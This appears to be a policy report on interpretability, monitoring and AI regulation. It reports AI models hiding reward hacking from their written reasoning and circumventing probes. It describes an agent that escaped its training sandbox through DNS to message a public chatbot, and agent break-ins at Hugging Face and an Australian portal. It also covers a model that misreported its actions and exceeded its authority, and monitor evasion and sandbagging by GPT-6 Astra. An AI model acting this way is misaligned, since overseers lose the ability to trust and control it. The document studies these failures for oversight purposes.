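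False alarms can also add up over repeated runs. At 1% per run, a sound model has almost a 10% chance of triggering at least one alarm in ten independent runs. At least one alarm in ten runs therefore raises the chance of a hidden aim to about 46%, compared with 57% for an alarm when the tool is run only once. An inspector who runs a tool ten times and reports only the alarm makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

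An inspector would learn more by reading a different layer, testing the model in a different situation, or using a tool that works on another principle. But two tools that depend on the model representing its aim in words will both fail if it doesn't.

### When a reading becomes a training target

The example so far assumes that the developer does not change the model after reading it. In Amodei's plan, the developer retrains the model and scans it again. The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from models' written reasoning.

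ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent* describes an OpenAI experiment from March 2025. The researchers found that models often stated in their reasoning that they meant to cheat on a task, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". They then trained a model to have cleaner reasoning. It cheated less at first, but later it continued to cheat without writing about it.

In October 2026 Google reported a similar result. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open mention of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the written reasoning less reliable as evidence, so anyone who judged the training by that text would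 have concluded that it was working.

Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to its safety report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Google also avoids using its monitors' outputs "as a training signal or intervention". Mowshowitz thinks such policies have so far kept written reasoning from degrading much, but that other factors, possibly including indirect pressure from training, are making it harder to monitor.

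The same thing can happen with a model's internals. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to lower the score of a probe. When they kept the probe fixed, the score fell but the harmful behaviour continued, so anyone relying on that probe would have wrongly reported no problem.

When Libon and colleagues kept updating the probe during training, the models became less harmful and more honest, with little loss of ability. One model, whose refusals the researchers had removed beforehand, answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as a delicious dish. A new probe fitted after training detected the unwanted property about as well as a probe on the original model. The researchers present these results as evidence against the view, which they attribute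 to Mowshowitz, that developers should never use interpretability signals in training.

How a probe is used in training also matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) compares two methods. The first traces how each weight affects the probe's score and adjusts the weights to lower that score directly. The second uses the score only to grade what the model wrote, and training then makes well-graded outputs more likely.

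They measured the damage with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. When training adjusted the reading directly, the original probe fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, but a newly fitted probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When training used the score only as a grade, the original probe stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

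In Fel and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by exploiting the grader, the original probe deteriorated even though training had suppressed the cheating. A deteriorated probe is therefore little evidence of whether the bad behaviour remains. The researchers call this effect "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because they don't want to suggest that the training process intends to conceal anything.

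In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) also found that the outcome depends on the training method. Probes remained useful after training on preferences between pairs of answers, but not after training on examples to imitate. Wehner and Fritz tested only toxic language, which is easy to see in a model's output anyway.

Google's lesson therefore applies partly to internals. If training has directly pushed down a fixed probe's reading, a low reading is poor evidence that the fault is gone. But information may be easier to recover from internals than from written reasoning. A new probe can often find a property that the old one no longer detects, whereas even a better reader can't find shortcuts in the text once the model stops writing about them. Fel and colleagues tested this on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and a commercial model might behave differently.

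A more basic limit is that training a new probe requires new labelled examples. Researchers can label examples of harmful answers or cheating because they can see which answers are harmful and which runs cheated. They can't label examples of a hidden aim that nobody has found, so they can't train a new probe for the kind of danger that inspection is most needed to detect.

A developer can also make a reading misleading without training on it, by choosing which model to release. Suppose a company uses the 90% tool from the example on a model with a hidden aim, gets an alarm, makes a small change that leaves the aim in place, and tests again. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing undetected, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions gets a clean report. A sound model would almost certainly get one too. If the company publishes only the clean report, an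 outsider who knows about the ten attempts should put the chance of a hidden aim at about 6.7%, six times the 1.1% that the same report would justify after a single attempt. The company may have acted in good faith, since a responsible developer would also fix a model and test it again. But the outsider can't interpret the final result without knowing how many versions failed before it and whether the tool helped to train any of them.

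## Do companies act on what they find?

Inspecting a model makes it safer only if someone acts on the results, and for now that is usually the company that wants to sell the model. The company may choose not to inspect it, because it does not have to explain faults that nobody has found. It may inspect the model and withhold the results, or publish only the reassuring ones. It may also publish everything and release the model anyway, which more disclosure would not prevent.

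### Why release can pay

A company can behave like this without bad intentions. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. The harm would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and repairs, and society as a whole, including the company, $50 billion. Delaying the release to fix the fault would remove the risk and cost $500 million.

| | Expected loss from releasing now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
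|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 5% × $2 billion = $100 million | $500 million | Release |
| Society | 5% × $50 billion = $2.5 billion | $500 million | Wait |

By releasing, the company comes out $400 million ahead on average, and society ends up $2 billion worse off. The company would rather wait only if the chance of harm were above 25%, but society would rather wait at anything above 1%. At every level of risk in between, a company that counts only its own losses releases a model that society would want it to hold back. (In reality the cost of delay also differs. Some of the sales that the company loses go to its rivals, which is no loss to society, but the public also has to wait for a useful product.)

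The same calculation affects whether the company has a reason to inspect the model. Suppose the 5% is the chance of a hidden aim, and the company has the weaker tool from the earlier example, which detects 12% of hidden aims and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound models. An alarm would raise the chance of harm to about 39% and the company's expected loss to about $770 million, so even a selfish company would delay the release. If the tool instead raised false alarms on 10% of sound models, an alarm would raise the chance to only about 6%, and the company would release the model whatever the tool found. It would then have no financial reason to run the tool, and it would have a reason not to, because ignoring an alarm would look bad later.

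### What has made companies stop

The clearest case of a company following up on a reading of a model's internals is modest. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helped Anthropic trace the problem to the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote any of it. In the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka in the user's message to champagne, which suggests that the mention of vodka had not triggered the switch.

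The investigation was good, but it hardly tests whether Anthropic would act against its own interests. A chatbot that lapses into Russian annoys customers, and bad training data is cheap to fix, so fixing the problem served both the company and the public.

The expensive decisions of 2026 rested on evidence other than inspections of models' internals. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run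 restarted on August 28.

A second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that when the agent's searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a published benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data and looked for the answer there. It then found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to pass messages to a public chatbot. The agent confirmed that this worked with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

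OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the model's reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. During the pause, OpenAI had other AI agents attack its training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on October 1 without live internet access.

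This was a real response, and OpenAI lost time on its most valuable work because of it. But it fell short of OpenAI's stated policy. In August the company had said that when its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm or else should pause the activity. An agent reaching the live internet seems to be such a breach. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert. Outsiders know about the delay because OpenAI reported it.

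OpenAI attributed the pause to a gap in its network controls, not to anything it had found in the model's activations. Probes are the first stage of its monitoring, and staff may halt a task after an alert from one, but OpenAI doesn't use them in its most advanced training runs.

Evidence from behaviour in in-house tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. A tester can find these faults by comparing the model's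 report with a log of its actions. No published account of the decision mentions evidence from the model's internals.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. He called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down for safety, but it isn't an example of the company acting on a finding.

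Outsiders can't easily check the delay, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale filing on October 26, where it listed safety measures among the risks to its business. The filing makes the delay more believable, since a false statement there carries legal risk, but it also means that what was presented as leadership in November had partly been disclosed already. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

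Anthropic has held back finished models too. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. He has also said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026.

No company is publicly known to have stopped a release because of a reading of a model's internals. Such readings do play a part in smaller decisions. OpenAI's safeguards around GPT-5.6 include classifiers that read the model's activations to detect people using it for cyberattacks, which presumably helps to block individual requests. But blocking a request costs a company very little compared with withholding a model.

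This doesn't show that companies have ignored alarming readings. The tools miss a lot, and their makers don't trust a reading until they have corroborated it by other means. If researchers confirm an internal alarm by testing the model's behaviour, the company may report it publicly as a behavioural finding. Some readings also don't justify a halt. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 after learning from its NLA that the model recognised tests without saying so, but recognising a test isn't misconduct. A fair test of Anthropic would be how it responded to a strong internal warning about a model that behaved well and was worth a lot of money, and there is no public record of such a warning.

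### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after finding that it was harder to supervise than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists this among the most important facts about the launch. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. These findings came from the model's text and actions rather than its internals, but they concern the method OpenAI relies on most when it doesn't use internals.

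OpenAI replied that Astra evaded monitors mostly when instructed to, and that researchers had found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. The company also judged Astra better behaved than Sol, and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let Astra use tools.

The claim about better behaviour matters most, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour against Astra as against Sol. But a model can get fewer flags either because it misbehaves less or because the monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. If two models each misbehave 1,000 times, and the monitors catch 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the other's, the second gets half as many flags. OpenAI had just reported that Astra was the harder of the two to monitor,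 so the flags alone can't show whether it behaved better.

Another test avoids this problem because the misbehaviour shows in the model's actions. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security tasks and planted decoy systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence that Astra is less prone to the kind of misbehaviour that embarrassed OpenAI. However, Mint reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to engage in a related kind, carrying out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These are attacks on software that other people go on to install.

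Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revision clarified how the decoy test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face break-in, and expanded the warning that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable. Readers needed these details to interpret the score of zero, but they came only after the launch. OpenAI did date the changes and describe them publicly.

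OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its actions and exceeded its authority, but it released GPT-6 Astra with a warning that its monitors might miss such behaviour. Releasing GPT-6 Astra was not plainly reckless, since a model that behaves better may be safer overall even if its monitors catch less. The contrast still looks uncomfortable, because if worse behaviour generally stops a release and weaker monitoring does not, a company could keep meeting its own release standards partly because it sees less of what its models do.

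Competition could push in the same direction. Astra uses looped Transformers, which send activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. OpenAI disputes a report that the technique may have made Astra's thinking less transparent. It told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. If an efficient design sells well and nobody is penalised for the lost visibility, the calculation at the start of this section favours the design.

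### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers have to get their findings to the people who make decisions, and sometimes to outsiders. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had been part of that process: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He and Balesni were also lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that recommended reading models' written reasoning.

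The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. He suspects the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

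OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the company's full statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders say that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes, that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for doing so. They don't describe the further breach because, they say, they generally keep employment matters private.

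The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employer may stay silent about a dismissal for good or bad reasons. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the three requests in the researchers' letter: to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. However, OpenAI reached an agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research in November, so the dismissals have not ended its work with outsiders.

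Whoever is right, a researcher with an unwelcome finding now knows that three colleagues who worked closely with outside organisations lost their jobs, but doesn't know exactly which actions OpenAI objected to. The letter asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with such organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because even cautious employees can't be sure they are following rules that nobody has stated. This matters a great deal for inspecting models' internals, since only a few people inside a company can do it, and outsiders may never learn that a result exists.

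### What companies publish

The companies' best answer to the charge that they conceal findings is that they publish ones that make them look bad. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI drew attention to the model's reduced monitorability, and it has also described its confusion over the September breach. Anthropic reported that an NLA had shown Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after the model cheated on a training task, and it later withdrew its charitable account of other incidents. Google disclosed a training mistake that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of all three companies, says their risk reports often reveal embarrassing or alarming facts.

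This record makes it unlikely that companies suppress all their bad findings, but a company could publish many and still withhold others. Suppose a company knows that 10 of its 100 models have a serious fault, and it publishes half of these findings. Readers see five admissions, but five of the other 95 models also have a serious fault that the company knows about, so the chance that any given one of them does is still about 5%. Readers can't conclude much from the lack of a published fault unless they know how many bad findings the company withholds, and they can't tell that from the published ones.

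Companies can also be selective about when they disclose incidents. Global News reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. A company can also describe the same decision differently to different audiences, as Anthropic did when it presented a delay to investors as a risk and to the public as an example. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its working policy. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

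Even when outside testers find a flaw in a model, the company's fix may not be independently checked. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards against harmful cyber requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious attacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that version, so although the fix may have worked, the public had only OpenAI's assurance.

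### Reputation and recruitment

Reputation may restrain companies more than the opening example suggests. In that example, the company would be indifferent between releasing and waiting if serious harm cost it $10 billion instead of $2 billion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company. For a company that size, $10 billion is 1% of its value, and a badly handled disaster could easily cost more. Caution may also cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the announcement caused.

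But investors and customers can punish only what they find out about. They would punish a visible break-in at once, but they may never learn that a company set aside a suspicious reading from a model, especially if the harm comes years later or people can't trace it to that model. Reputation therefore works better against faults that already show in behaviour than against hidden ones. Companies can also earn a reputation through public statements. Bullock argues that Anthropic's lobbying has not matched its chief executive's essays, and that people should therefore judge the company by its actions.

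Amodei puts more weight on competition for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

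Many staff do seem to care. Shortly before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of employees at the leading AI companies. Companies that compete for such people have a reason to adopt practices that recruits can see, such as publishing interpretability research or pausing a training run. But recruits can't reward a company for acting on a reading they have never heard of, and the dismissals at OpenAI have probably made employees who know of such readings more careful about mentioning them. Amodei himself wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

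## Does any law require inspection, or action on what it finds?

None of the main laws on advanced AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, requires developers to examine their models' internals. All four require developers to disclose something about risk, and from 2028 Illinois will also require outside audits. Only the EU explicitly lets a regulator take a model off the market because of what an evaluation found.

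### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, set the pattern for the other two states. The law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading its developer's control as one way such an incident could happen, so it covers the kind of failure that inspectors of internals worry about.

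SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses these risks and how it weighs the results when deciding whether to release a model. This is the closest the law comes to requiring interpretability. A company that promised in its framework to probe every new model for deception would break the law by skipping the probe. But no company has to make that promise, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise promising very little. A company can also withdraw a promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

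With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. These summaries give the company's conclusions but not the measurements behind them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception is broad because the inspection tools are so unreliable. A company that disregarded a warning from a natural language autoencoder could truthfully say that the tool often invents things.

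New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and copies most of this. It also bars a large developer from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. More promisingly, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements. It could perhaps use this power to make companies report the results of their interpretability tests, without new legislation.

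Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" and must report its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed.

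The auditor's job, however, is to check compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports. Suppose a company's framework says that it will run a deception probe and that senior staff will review the result before release. The probe raises an alarm, the staff review it, and they release the model anyway. An auditor could correctly report that the company had complied. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model's weights and activations, but an auditor wouldn't need them to check that the review took place.

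### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The article doesn't mention inspecting a model's internals. As interpretability matures, regulators might argue that it has become part of the state of the art, and that developers therefore have a duty to inspect their models under the existing law.

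Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself if a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough for white-box access, though it doesn't mention weights or activations. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, these enforcement powers apply from August 2, 2026.

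A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give internal and external evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies have considerable discretion over what is appropriate, and may take security into account. The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

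| Law | Must anyone examine internals? | Must the company disclose findings? | May outsiders look? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, unless the company's own framework promises it | Summaries of risk assessments to the public; incidents to the state within 15 days | Only if the company invites them | The act gives no such power |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | Only if the company invites them | Not on safety grounds; a developer must file a statement to operate |
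| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | An auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Not on safety grounds; a developer must file a statement to operate |
| EU AI Act and code | No, but evaluations must reflect the state of the art | Mostly to the Commission, with summaries for the public where needed | Yes: the Commission and its experts, and outside evaluators under the code | Nobody has to approve a release, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

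### What falls through the gaps

In the three states, the duty to report an incident depends on how a model acts. One kind of "critical safety incident" is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a probe and a natural language autoencoder both point to a hidden aim in a model that has behaved perfectly, the company has no incident to report, because the model hasn't deceived anyone yet. The company might have to mention the finding in its next risk summary, but only if it had treated the reading as part of a risk assessment.

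The exception for tests is sensible, since researchers routinely stage deception and a state office doesn't need a report on each experiment. Unfortunately, most findings about internals also come from staged tests.

The public sees little of what companies do report. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals. In Illinois, the company redacts the audit report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted copy. The statute does exempt unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain some. A regulator who sees only the redacted version can't judge whether the redactions were fair.

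Finding competent auditors may also be hard. Financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers often lack audit experience or the required independence, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. These fines are small compared with the losses in the earlier example, where a company expected to lose $100 million by releasing a risky model and $500 million by waiting. If the release also broke the company's own framework and a $3 million fine were certain, releasing would cost $103 million, still far less than the $500 million for waiting. Under the EU's 3% ceiling, a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, which would make waiting cheaper if the company expected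 to pay it.

### Why lawmakers have hesitated

Legislators had little to mandate when they wrote the first of these laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He therefore asked at first only for disclosure, hoping it would show lawmakers what to regulate. Anthropic had an interest in lighter rules, but the worry about detailed rules was reasonable in the case of interpretability. A 2024 law requiring scans with sparse autoencoders would have tied companies to a tool that Google DeepMind's researchers soon moved away from.

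A mandate would also need a standard for passing, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Inspection detected the same planted aim at one layer of a model but not at another. A company told only to "inspect the internals" could comply by choosing a layer, tool and alarm threshold that made the scan almost certain to find nothing.

Lawyers have run into similar trouble with simpler algorithms. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, argues that explanation techniques are often too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for legal use. His clearest case is American credit law. A lender that refuses someone a loan must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it used, and official guidance suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator warned that explanations based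 on an approximate model of the lender's algorithm might not be accurate enough. Most tools for reading large language models would struggle with that standard, because they are approximate too. (Credit law concerns one decision about one applicant. Ruling out a hidden aim is a good deal harder.)

O'Shaughnessy also describes an approach that suits uncertain evidence better. In non-binding guidance on the models banks use, the Federal Reserve recommends several tests, on the grounds that one is rarely enough. It also asks banks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent people with enough influence to change the outcome. Regulators could similarly require AI companies to disclose which interpretability tools they tried, with what settings and error rates, and to let qualified outsiders try others. The methods are immature, which is a good reason not to require companies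 to show that an inspection found no problems, but a weak reason not to require disclosure and access.

### Proposals to go further

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay, sets out the proposal in detail. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Every six months they would publish a risk report with enough detail for a reader to reach roughly the same view of the risk as someone with all of the company's information. No current report would easily meet that standard.

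An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish a review saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. The framework doesn't mention interpretability in its obligations on developers, and "access to the developer's most capable models" doesn't necessarily include access to their internals.

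Anthropic offers options for when an agency could block a model, but doesn't choose one. The agency could act if a company hadn't completed the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one proposed safeguard, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. That would protect companies from political favouritism, which is a real danger. But if government scientists found a hidden aim in the model that the company and its evaluator had both missed, the agency would have no grounds to act.

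Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also said critics were likely to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 is firmer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out its five principles for legislation:

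1. Companies must assess risk when they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and must publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or approved third party tests and audits models, and the authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the agency can extend the wait.
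5. A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

Interpretability is not on this list either, though the third principle could let outsiders see readings of a model's internals. The second and fifth would fill the largest gap in the state laws, since a company can already do a lot of damage with a model it uses only in-house.

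Critics doubt both the plan and Anthropic's commitment to it. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points to the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, an industry draft from October. That bill would have done nearly the opposite of what the essay asks, by overriding certain state laws and allowing the government to block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

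All the largest American developers have accepted something much weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document names no common auditor and no testing method. Each company could therefore hire its own auditor to apply a standard the company had helped to write. The one-page accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met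 Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, Common Dreams reports. The ban wouldn't rely on inspection to prove that a model has no hidden aim, which is an advantage when nobody can prove it. Officials would still have to decide which models are superintelligent, and a model might deliberately do badly on their tests. Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

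### Complying without changing anything

Disclosure rules can do harm if they give official approval to companies' usual practices. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn of a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. They compare it to Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported. Many advocates had wanted to ban police use of the technology, but the law provided for optional audits instead. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think Amodei's plan has a similar flaw and would likely result in "safety-washing", because scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model may become.

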